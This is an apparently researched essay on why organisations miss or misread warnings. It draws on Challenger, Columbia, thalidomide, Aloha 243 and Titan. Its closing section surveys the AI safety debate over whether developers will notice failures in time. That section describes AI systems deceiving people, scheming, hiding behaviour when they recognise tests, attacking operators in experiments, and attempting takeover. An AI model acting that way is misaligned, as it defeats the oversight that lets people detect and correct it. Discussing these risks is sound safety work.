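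Engineers blamed that failure on a leak test at too low a pressure, and used a higher pressure from then on. But the test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. The commission reports that as NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 88%. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches until the problem was solved, then waived it for six flights in a row.

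Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle's 24 successful flights were compatible with a disaster risk of nearly 12% per flight, by the formula for a record without disasters.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan argued instead that they had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that each small step had looked reasonable to them. NASA could respond by replacing the managers if they were at fault, but if Vaughan was right, their replacements would probably make similar decisions.

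The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's explanation. Seventeen years after Challenger, mostly different people had become used to foam hitting the shuttle, because earlier strikes had only required repairs. During the flight, Ham wrote that the reasoning NASA had used to keep flying after a recent foam loss "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia investigators also drew the parallel with Challenger, but Vaughan wrote most of that chapter of their report, so it is not independent support.

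### Who has to prove what

NASA normally required engineers to show that a shuttle was ready to fly. On the night before Challenger's launch, without anyone announcing the change, Thiokol's engineers had to show that it was not ready. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the commission that the company had tried to prove to Marshall that the booster would fail, but said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

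Nobody could have proved that a launch at 26°F was unsafe. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and the rings had held on the flight at that temperature. The same lack of data made it impossible to prove that the launch was safe. When evidence is this thin, the decision largely depends on which side has to prove its case.

The engineers analysing the damage to the space shuttle Columbia's wing needed pictures to find out how bad it was, but managers would get pictures only if the engineers first showed that the pictures were essential. The accident investigation board concluded that managers had required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

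Requiring the people who want to proceed to show that it is safe also has a drawback. No one can prove that a launch is perfectly safe, and Mulloy had a point when he said that a 53°F limit might delay flights until April. A workable rule has to set how much evidence of safety is enough. Signal detection theory implies that this amount should depend on how much worse a disaster is than a delay. The delay Thiokol first suggested was only until noon or the afternoon.

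### A reviewer who could say no

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

Kelsey and her colleagues thought the safety data for thalidomide were poor. Many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. The drug also made people sleepy but not animals, so animal tests that showed no harm might not apply to people. In February 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after taking the drug for a long time. She asked the company for more information about nerve damage, and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

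Richardson-Merrell repeatedly pressed Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, and her superiors to approve thalidomide. In November 1961, a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Some were American, because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

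When Kelsey first objected to the drug, she had detected a problem but had not diagnosed it or predicted the birth defects. Her position still allowed her to act, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and inadequate data were a sufficient reason to refuse. Boisjoly had a similar doubt the night before the Challenger launch. When NASA managers asked him to quantify it, he said he couldn't, and his doubt became much less persuasive.

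Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. Kelsey had to keep declaring the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. If she had felt uneasy but done nothing, the drug would have gone on sale.

She also had no responsibility for the drug's sales or launch date. Mulloy, by contrast, was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly and also had the authority to waive the constraint on launching them. This is a bad arrangement even for a conscientious manager, because the same person bears the consequences of a delay and decides whether the evidence justifies one.

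### What NASA tried to copy

Having safety staff at meetings is not enough to solve this problem. Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia's wing, but the board found them passive. NASA's most senior safety official left the decision about pictures to the shuttle's managers. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003), a chapter of the same report, adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

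The investigators recommended an *independent technical authority*, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A manager like Mulloy could then argue for a waiver but not grant it himself.

One model was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy's programme managers can choose only among options that separate technical experts have judged acceptable. The investigators also looked at the Navy's nuclear reactor programme and at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch.

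The Navy says it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Other improvements in submarines and crew training may also have contributed to this drop in losses.

Independence makes it easier for people to act on their doubts, but it does not create those doubts. An independent engineer who had read the same O-ring reports every month for four years might also have come to see the damage as normal. Independent oversight also depends on the organisation accepting it, and the company that built the Titan submersible avoided outside certification. A regulator can also weaken independence by handing its checks to employees of the company it regulates, as happened with the 737 MAX.

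### Did someone always know?

Inquiries study disasters, so they rarely come across warnings that turned out to be wrong. This makes the four cases weaker evidence than they seem that someone always knows beforehand and that organisations need only listen.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of which are dangerous. Its observers warn about 90% of the dangerous decisions and 10% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the observers are better than most that researchers have measured.

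| | Dangerous decisions | Harmless decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 9 | 99 |
| Nobody warned | 1 | 891 |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

If the organisation ignores every warning and all 10 dangerous decisions end in disaster, investigators will find that someone had warned about nine of them. But before the disasters, a manager faces 108 warnings, of which only nine, or one in twelve, are right, and has to decide without knowing which ones they are.

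Finding that somebody warned of a problem means even less in a large organisation. If 20 people consider each decision, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one, 88% of harmless decisions will draw at least one objection. Investigators could then find an ignored warning before almost any event, including one that nobody had foreseen.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. Those told that the British had won rated that outcome much more likely than those who weren't told the ending. They also rated different facts as relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

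The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described the same difficulty in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. American intelligence had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack, but they arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere, and it was obvious only afterwards which ones mattered. Roberto, in *What You Don't Know*, draws a different lesson from her book, stressing her remark about people's "stubborn attachment to existing beliefs". Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because a more open-minded official would still have had to pick out the right signs.

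Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that the outcome alone is a poor guide to how well someone decided, because good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones can turn out well.

Hindsight can even make a warning about one problem look like a prediction of another. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged Boeing to stop production because overworked staff were making mistakes. His warning looked prophetic after the crashes, although it was about assembly rather than MCAS. Ethiopian investigators did blame a production defect for the sensor failure in the second crash, but American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

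### Which warnings hold up

A fairer test is what people could have worked out at the time from all the evidence, including the uneventful cases. This test can be applied to Challenger. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only those flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Leaving out the flights without damage was the same mistake as studying only disasters.

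| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

These counts come from the commission. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with ring damage would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data and because damage to a ring is not the same as failure. Even so, the engineers' concern was well founded, and anyone with the flight records could have checked it in an afternoon.

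But this doesn't mean the engineers had known all along. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager in Florida who argued hardest against the launch, had asked NASA seven weeks earlier to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system. One of his staff had drafted the request and later told the commission why: "Because I was asked to do it."

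Dunn's warning also holds up well, because he described the mistake operators later made. The FAA's estimate after the first MAX crash holds up too. The Columbia warning is weaker as a prediction. Rocha and his team were worried, but they thought the damage could be anything from acceptable to horrible, and they eventually accepted an analysis that found no danger. They were clearly right, though, to ask for a way to find out.

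Even a warning with a one-in-twelve chance of being right is worth acting on if the response would prevent the disaster and do less than a twelfth as much harm. Taking pictures of Columbia would have interrupted some experiments. Grounding an aircraft fleet is far more disruptive, but it can still be worth it when hundreds of lives are at risk.

Often the best response to a warning is a second check. Suppose the organisation in the example checks all 108 warnings with a second test that is independent of the first and equally accurate. The test would confirm about 8 of the 9 true warnings and 10 of the 99 false ones. Managers would then have to stop about 18 decisions instead of 108, and nearly half of the confirmed warnings would be right.

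Warnings that people acted on are also hard to judge, because the danger may have been smaller than it seemed. In 1978, a student's question led the engineer William LeMessurier to recheck his design for the Citicorp tower in New York. According to Roberto, LeMessurier calculated that diagonal winds could bring the tower down because builders had used bolts where he had planned welds. He told the bank's leaders, who had the building reinforced. Roberto presents him as a model problem-finder. But in 2019, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that diagonal winds were probably less dangerous than LeMessurier had thought. His warning may have been a false alarm, although it would still have been right to investigate.

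Kelsey's case is also subject to selection bias. People remember her because thalidomide was dangerous, and few remember reviewers who delayed a useful drug over a doubt that proved unfounded. Her case shows what a reviewer with authority can do when a doubt is justified, but not how often reviewers' doubts are justified.

### Telling good warnings from bad

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence company, tried to identify the warnings that deserve attention in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied people who had correctly predicted disasters, including Hurricane Katrina's flooding of New Orleans and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. From these cases they drew up a list of features in four groups:

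- the warning itself, for instance whether people dismiss it because nothing like it has happened before
- the decision-makers, who may lack the expertise to understand it or each assume that it is someone else's job
- the person giving it, who is typically a proven expert, relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible
- the critics, who may have a professional stake in the accepted view or attack the person instead of the data

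The list is a useful reminder of bad reasons for rejecting a warning, but it has the same weakness as the inquiries when used to find true warnings. Clarke and Eddy chose people who had been right, so they could not show that these features are less common among people who were wrong. Someone with a mistaken theory may also feel personally responsible, question the consensus and have critics with something to lose.

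A feature helps identify true warnings only if it is more common in them than in false ones. In the example with 9 true and 99 false warnings, suppose that proven experts with data give 80% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones. About 7 true and 20 false warnings then come from such experts, and the chance that one of these warnings is right is 27%, compared with 8% for all warnings. If such experts also give 80% of the false warnings, the chance stays at 8%. Clarke and Eddy's cases provide the percentage for true warnings but not for false ones.

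Some groups of features are probably more useful than others for telling true warnings from false ones. Expertise and data are plausibly more common in true warnings. The features of decision-makers and critics mostly explain why people ignore a warning, and people ignore false warnings for many of the same reasons. People may unfairly dismiss an outlandish warning, but most outlandish warnings are probably wrong.

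Clarke and Eddy also applied their list to people whose predictions nobody could yet check, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on advanced AI. He fits the list, which is a reason to examine his arguments but weak evidence that he is right.

It may be more useful to look at whether the person giving a warning explained how the harm would happen and how someone could check. Dunn described the valve, the operators' mistake and the conditions under which it would damage the fuel. His colleagues could have tested his advice with a calculation, including whether it would overfill the system. Boisjoly's concern about cold rubber could be tested against the records of 24 flights. Rocha did not know how bad the damage to Columbia was, but he could say exactly which photograph would help him find out.

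## Failures that give no readable warning, or too little time

A photograph of Columbia's wing would have helped Rocha because engineers knew what a hole in its front edge would do during re-entry. Without a sound theory of the system, even a perceptive and brave observer can see a warning sign and not know what it means. Even an observer who understands the sign can do little if disaster follows before anyone can work out a response and carry it out.

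### A crack that was supposed to be harmless

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and she died. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived.

The Boeing 737 was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, although Boeing had planned for 75,000. *89,680 Cycles* (Tim, 2026) explains that short island hops are hard on an aircraft because every flight pressurises and depressurises the fuselage.

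Engineers knew that this would eventually crack the metal, but they did not expect the cracks to be catastrophic. Boeing had fixed reinforcing strips to the inside of the skin. When a growing crack reached a strip, it was supposed to turn and open a small flap, letting the air out gently enough for the pilots to land. Engineers had tested the idea by driving blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the tears had stopped as expected.

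On the Aloha aircraft, the glue between overlapping skin panels had failed in places and the metal had corroded. The rivets then carried the load that the glue should have shared, and tiny cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes at once. These cracks joined into a single tear that ran past the strips. A test that began with one large cut in sound metal could not have revealed this.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer disputes the usual assumption that behind every failure is an error somebody could have foreseen. He calls a failure an *epistemic accident* if it happens because a reasonable and widely accepted engineering belief turns out to be false. Every test leaves out some features of the real world, so engineers have to judge which ones matter. Some of those judgments will be wrong, and the engineers can't know in advance which. Downer expects epistemic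 accidents to be most common in new kinds of technology, where engineers have had little experience to correct the theory.

Aloha 243 is a debatable example, because some people knew about the cracks. Boeing had been warning airlines about the glued joints since the 1970s, and in 1987 it advised them to inspect every such joint. The FAA required inspections of only some joints, and the one where the tear probably began was not among them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance staff for missing the damage. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told nobody.

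Downer could reply that after an accident, investigators can nearly always find a broken rule or a doubt that people ignored. He could also say that people who knew about the cracks still expected the strips to contain a tear, so they could see the cracks as a maintenance problem but not as a sign that the roof might come off. That seems right. The false belief made the accident more likely, but a thorough inspection would have saved the aircraft even if the inspectors had shared it.

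A regulator can't use the concept to identify which technologies rest on a dangerous false belief, because nobody can list the false beliefs that engineers have not yet discovered. A company can also use the concept as an excuse, by claiming after a disaster that nobody could have known.

Airliners are also extremely safe, which is surprising if any design can contain undetectable errors. To explain this, Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models alone could never establish such high reliability. Manufacturers achieve it by changing their designs slowly and learning from a vast number of flights, including the ones that crash. After the Aloha accident, for example, the industry began looking for widespread small cracks in old aircraft. Fear of Landing's *Aloha Air 243 Becomes Relevant Thirty Years Later* (2018) suggests that the accident may have changed maintenance more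 than any other. A technology that changes quickly, or that cannot be allowed to fail even once, has no such history to learn from.

### Faults that combine

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents even if engineers understand every part. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. It is *tightly coupled* if each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little slack for anyone to stop or improvise. If a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a failure that nobody can understand in time to stop it. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

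Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. Besides the stuck valve and the misleading water level, the operators had to deal with closed valves on a backup water supply. A light also made it look as if the stuck valve had shut, when it showed only that the control system had signaled it to shut. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and added to the confusion, which fits Perrow's warning that safeguards make a system more complex. The leak continued for over two hours until someone closed another valve in the same pipe, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived.

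Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety to constant training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Perrow's supporters answer that a good record may not last. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. He found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory fitted better.

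Perrow's theory is also hard to test because he gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. Even Three Mile Island fits it imperfectly. Bert Dunn had described the operators' mistake 13 months earlier, so the combination of faults was not beyond human understanding, although the people in the control room had never seen his memo. Perrow himself thought that most accidents had simpler causes, and he later blamed the Challenger disaster on ordinary management failure.

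The two theories suggest different remedies. In a normal accident, operators may understand each sign but not what the signs mean together, so a simpler system or a slower process would help. Before an epistemic accident, everyone may misread the same sign for the same reason, and only new evidence about how the system behaves can correct them.

### The Titan submersible

Titan's hull was simpler than a reactor, but engineers had little experience with anything like it. The American company OceanGate built the submersible to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. The main part of the hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. According to NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), there are no known recognised standards for carbon-fibre submersible hulls.

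Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, relied on sensors to show when the hull was wearing out. Acoustic sensors monitored it for the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how much it deformed under pressure. Rush said they would give ample warning of a failure.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan hull before his team took it over, according to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). In January 2018, he listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He reported visible *delamination*, or separation between the layers, in pieces that the builders had cut from the ends of the cylinder. In OceanGate's *Cyclops 2 Quality Control Inspection Report* (2018), he also wrote that the engineering director had refused to give him the viewport's test results.

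At a two-hour meeting the next day, Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. He also objected that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds, according to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, which uses Titan in an argument about AI. OceanGate dismissed him four days after the meeting.

Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against seamen who report dangers. The agency had a backlog and never began an investigation, and its email about the case never reached the intended Coast Guard official. OceanGate sued Lochridge, and he withdrew the complaint that December.

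The first hull was indeed defective. In April 2019, the owner of another submersible joined a deep dive and heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that they suggested a worsening flaw in one part of the hull. Two months later, an employee found a crack, which had started from a delamination beneath the surface. The engineering director refused to approve the hull for the *Titanic*, and OceanGate dismissed him too, but it retired the hull. The noises had come before the crack was visible, and the crack was found before any disaster, which may have strengthened Rush's belief that a failing hull would give plenty of warning.

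OceanGate then tested two small models for a second hull. One imploded at the pressure found at a depth of 2,800 metres, and engineers stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail. They blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and decided to build the real hull from five separate layers, each about an inch thick, glued together. They never tested a model made this way. The full-size hull passed a test at the pressure found at 4,200 metres, and in 2021 and 2022 it reached the *Titanic* 13 times.

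### The bang and the strain readings

On 15 July 2022, Titan was nearing the surface after its 80th numbered dive, counting those of the first hull, when the people inside and the crew of a small boat heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of noise, and some of the strain readings jumped at the same moment. Rush decided that the hull had probably shifted in its frame. When the engineering director, a software engineer by training, reported the change in strain to him, Rush said, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

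OceanGate plotted strain against the time of day, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB later plotted the same readings against depth. Water pressure rises in proportion to depth, so the plot for a sound hull should be roughly a straight line. It was, up to and including the dive with the bang. On the next three dives, the lines from some gauges were bent over the first few hundred metres of depth and straight below that.

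That pattern suggests that layers had separated. At shallow depths they could deform independently, but deeper down the water pressed them together and they behaved almost like a solid wall again. Investigators found support for this explanation in the wreckage, where the surface of the glue between the first two layers had rubbed flat, so those layers must have been moving against each other before the implosion.

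Titan made its next three dives within eight days of the bang, two of them to the *Titanic*. It then spent about seven months outdoors in Newfoundland, through much of a freezing winter, without a cover that would have cost 1,750 Canadian dollars. In 2023, a ship towed it nearly 3,000 nautical miles across open ocean. On 18 June, during its first deep dive of the season, the hull imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board. The last message, sent seven seconds earlier, was about dropping two weights and mentioned no alarm. Investigators could not recover the sensor data from that dive, so nobody knows whether the system gave a warning.

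### What was unreadable and what OceanGate ignored

| Sign or missing knowledge | Could anyone have read it then? | What OceanGate did |
|---|---|---|
| Delamination in offcuts from the first hull | Yes, by eye | Dismissed Lochridge |
| Two failed models of the second hull | Yes | Changed the building method but did not test a new model |
| How many dives the second hull would survive | Only after testing similar hulls until they failed | Did no such tests |
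| The bang and the changed strain readings | Yes, as a reason to stop diving | Dived three more times |
| Damage between the 2022 and 2023 seasons | Not from sensors that ran only during dives | Left the hull outdoors, then towed it |

The acoustic warnings were almost impossible to interpret. The display turned yellow after 30 loud signals in one dive and red after 50, but these limits came from the first hull and the small models, which OceanGate had built differently. Nobody knew what a glued five-layer hull would sound like before it failed. A Boeing engineer told investigators that the hull could buckle without setting off an alert. The count also reset to zero on every dive, so the system did not track cumulative damage across dives.

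OceanGate was largely responsible for this ignorance. Testing several hulls to destruction would have taken money and time, but it could have shown what the sounds meant. The US Coast Guard also concluded that three of the eight acoustic sensors had not worked during the 2022 season. The engineering director maintained that all eight had worked, but said he had been unaware that three recorded no data.

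The changed strain readings, by contrast, could be examined without any new theory of carbon fibre, because plotting strain against depth is a standard method. The investigators already knew that the hull had failed, and before the implosion nobody could have used the plot to predict when it would. But the plot would have shown that the hull had changed in several places just after a bang, which is enough to detect a problem without diagnosing it. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken the hull out of service at once.

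Titan is therefore a poor example of an epistemic accident. The profession did not share Rush's confidence, and in 2018 more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter warning him about his approach. As at NASA and Boeing, people with authority set aside a concern they could have investigated. But even a chief executive who took every concern seriously could not have used the acoustic system as Rush intended, because nobody had done the tests needed to interpret its readings.

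### How long the detection window stays open

Even a readable sign has to appear early enough. Suppose that a hazard grows steadily, doubling in size every T months. If D is the smallest size anyone can detect, its size t months after reaching D is

size = D × 2^(t/T)

Harm becomes unavoidable when the hazard reaches a critical size, C. Setting the size equal to C and solving for t gives the detection window:

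detection window = T × log₂(C ÷ D)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two sizes. If the critical size is 16 times the smallest detectable size, there are four doublings, so a hazard that doubles every three months leaves a window of 12 months.

If someone checks once a month and has an independent 30% chance of catching the hazard each time, the chance that they miss it in all n checks is 0.7ⁿ.

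| Doubling time | Detection window | Monthly checks | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 12 | 1.4% |
| 2 months | 8 months | 8 | 6% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 | 24% |
| Half a month | 2 months | 2 | 49% |

In every row, the observer has a 30% chance of catching the hazard at each check. When the doubling time drops from three months to one, monthly checks go from missing about one hazard in 70 to missing nearly one in four. To get back to one in 70, the organisation would have to check about every ten days or raise the chance of catching the hazard at each check to 66%.

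An instrument that can detect a hazard at half the previous size adds just one doubling time to the window. That is three extra months for the slow hazard but only one for the fast hazard, where time is shortest.

If people also need two months to agree on a remedy and carry it out, they must notice the hazard at least two months before it would cause harm. This raises the chance of missing the slow hazard from 1.4% to 3%, and the fast one from 24% to 49%.

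This simple model generously assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose that in 10% of cases nobody can read the sign, and that the model holds for the rest. Twelve monthly checks would then miss about 11% of hazards instead of 1.4%, and extra checks could never bring that below 10%. But most hazards become easier to see as they grow, so the later checks may catch more than 30%.

### Why inspection intervals need a known rate of growth

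Aircraft engineers use much the same reasoning to decide how often to inspect for cracks. They estimate how many flights a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably find to the size at which the structure might fail. They schedule inspections often enough to give at least two chances of finding the crack in that time. If the growth takes 20,000 flights, for instance, they might inspect every 10,000.

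This method relies on regular inspections and on knowing how fast a crack grows once it has started, so engineers don't need to predict when one will start. *Anatomy of a Disaster* quotes an engineer who says it is practically impossible to tell beforehand whether cracking will begin in 20 years or tomorrow.

Each time a crack in metal doubles in length, the doubling usually takes less time than the one before. In a standard formula, growth per flight is proportional to the stress intensity at the crack's tip raised to a power m, which is between about 2 and 4 for many metals. Stress intensity rises roughly with the square root of the crack's length. The crack therefore doubles at regular intervals if m is 2, as in the simple model, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before if m is 4.

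If m is 4 and the first doubling takes three months, the four doublings take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 months, or about 5.6 months instead of 12. Monthly checks that each catch 30% of cracks would then miss 17% of them overall. An inspector who measured only the first doubling and assumed the rest would take as long would expect the four doublings to take about twice as long as they really do.

Engineers also have to measure crack growth in the right unit. Aloha scheduled its major inspections by flight hours, but pressurisation damages a fuselage once per flight. The aircraft's flights averaged about 24 minutes, so it accumulated flights about twice as fast as Boeing's maintenance plan assumed. A schedule based on flights would have helped, but it would still have relied on estimates for single cracks, which do not apply when many small cracks join up.

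OceanGate had no damage growth rate from which to set inspection intervals for Titan. The NTSB notes that manufacturers work out these intervals through testing and modelling, and OceanGate had not tested how the hull's glued layers would wear out. The damage did not grow steadily either. Some layers apparently separated in an instant, the strain readings showed no clear further change over the next three dives, and the hull then suffered more damage while the sensors were off. The three similar readings could not show how many dives were left, though they might have looked reassuring. The safe response to the bang was to inspect the hull before anyone dived in it again. OceanGate's staff considered ultrasonic inspection of such a thick hull impractical or impossible, so in practice the company would have had to retire it.

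## Whether AI developers will see problems in time

OceanGate had sensors on Titan's hull but had not done the tests its staff needed to interpret the readings. Some AI safety researchers think AI developers are in much the same position. Others expect developers to learn from small failures, as aircraft engineers do.

### Will small failures come first?

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student, made the optimistic case to AI Impacts in 2019. He expected AI systems to improve gradually, so he thought they would fail in survivable ways before any could fail in a way that killed everyone. Researchers would notice the smaller failures and correct their causes. His very rough guess was a 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people who worry about the far future.

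Shah's example was fairness. Somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers pay attention to a visible problem, but it doesn't show that a company would stop using a profitable system because of one.

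Deception is a harder case. Shah thought an AI system that caused human extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, because otherwise they would have switched it off. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system deceiving someone. He also said historical case studies could change his mind about how researchers handle problems. Other fields have a mixed record. NASA's engineers responded to one O-ring failure with a stronger leak test that made damage more common, while the airline industry learned to look for widespread small cracks after the Aloha accident.

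By December 2025, Shah was in charge of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can, and *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. He told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour of current systems was weak evidence about future ones. His original worry was about AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow, and he thought AI had not yet reached that point. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. He says in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of the interview, that if the team were unprepared for a problem it saw coming, the options would include slowing down, pausing development or talking to governments.

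Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his response to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. AI has improved continuously so far, and companies keep giving it more to do. If AI systems tended to act covertly for their own ends, Barak would expect people to see the resulting accidents get worse with each version. He doesn't assume that people would respond well, and if there is a disaster, he expects it to come after they have "had many shots and missed them all". The reviewer Clara Collier, whom *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes, also inferred from gradual progress that people will get more than one try.

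### Signs without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't make good use of warning signs without a theory of how an AI system's drives will change as it becomes more capable. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they note that researchers can sometimes get current systems to try to kill their operators in controlled experiments. Nobody can be certain whether such a system is reasoning strategically or playing the part of an AI in a story. An engineer who wants to carry on can assume it is playing a part, and may usually be right.

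Shah has looked at many such examples and mostly thinks they resemble role-play, or an AI protecting values that its developers might approve of. Like the nurse and the trainee looking at the same baby, the two sides interpret the same evidence differently. A tested theory could show which interpretation is right, but neither side has one.

The signs may also become harder to see as AI systems get better at recognising tests. Yudkowsky and Soares write that current systems still sometimes mistake a test for reality, but that this is starting to change. A system that recognises a test may hide worrying behaviour during it.

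### The test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the most important test comes too late. Their *A Closer Look at Before and After* distinguishes the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. After that point, researchers have to rely on methods they could test safely only before it. Suppose a country wants to make a man its dictator and first tries him out as the mock dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up, so the trial gives little evidence of what he would do with an army.

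Barak argues that companies will deploy many AI systems, giving them the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, and perhaps eventually putting one in charge of a town or a province. The danger would stay hidden only if all of these systems concealed their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which he considers very unlikely.

A reader of Barak's essay described a scenario in which AI systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their plans but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, which differ from the dangerous ones in being easy to catch. If AI systems become able to attempt a takeover before they can reliably hide their plans, Barak is probably right that people will see failed attempts. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which ability comes first,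 and either could come first even if progress is gradual.

In a 2021 written debate, published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah separated two claims about having only one try. He accepted that people would die if they built a superintelligence they had failed to align and could not control. But he mostly rejected the claim that work on weaker, controllable systems would teach them almost nothing about that situation.

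Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. In the 1950s, researchers at Dartmouth College hoped to make great progress on AI in a single summer. When they failed, they learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

Yudkowsky also described how he expected things to go wrong. In his scenario, an AI system at DeepMind visibly starts trying to manipulate people, and the staff recognise this as a warning sign. But the only fixes they know hide the sign without removing its cause, and meanwhile it is becoming easier for other developers to build similar systems. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if no real fix existed and developers had not agreed to stop racing each other. In this exchange, the two disagreed less about whether developers would notice a problem than about whether they would have a fix that worked.

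It is hard to see what would settle this. Shah suggested a bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. He withdrew the suggestion when it became clear that Yudkowsky meant a failure that kills everyone, which would leave no one to collect on the bet.

### What high-reliability engineers have that AI developers lack

Engineers sometimes build things that have to work the first time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not rehearse the flight, but the instrument worked.

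In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes explains how high-reliability engineering teams work. They first establish exactly what the device must do and what conditions it must survive. Then they develop models that predict its behaviour from the properties of its parts, and run tests that produce many measurements to compare with those predictions. If a measurement differs from the prediction, the model has left something out, even if the device passed the test.

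Byrnes thinks AI developers can't yet take even the first of these steps. Suppose a company wants an AI system to found and run an innovative business on its own. Nobody can write down what the system should do each day, because much of its value would come from ideas nobody has had yet.

Byrnes argues that if developers specified only what the system must not do, a capable system that obeyed the letter of the list would find loopholes, however long the list was. If developers could make it obey the spirit of the list, a single entry telling it not to do bad things would be enough. He suspects that a useful specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and he says he doesn't know how to write one.

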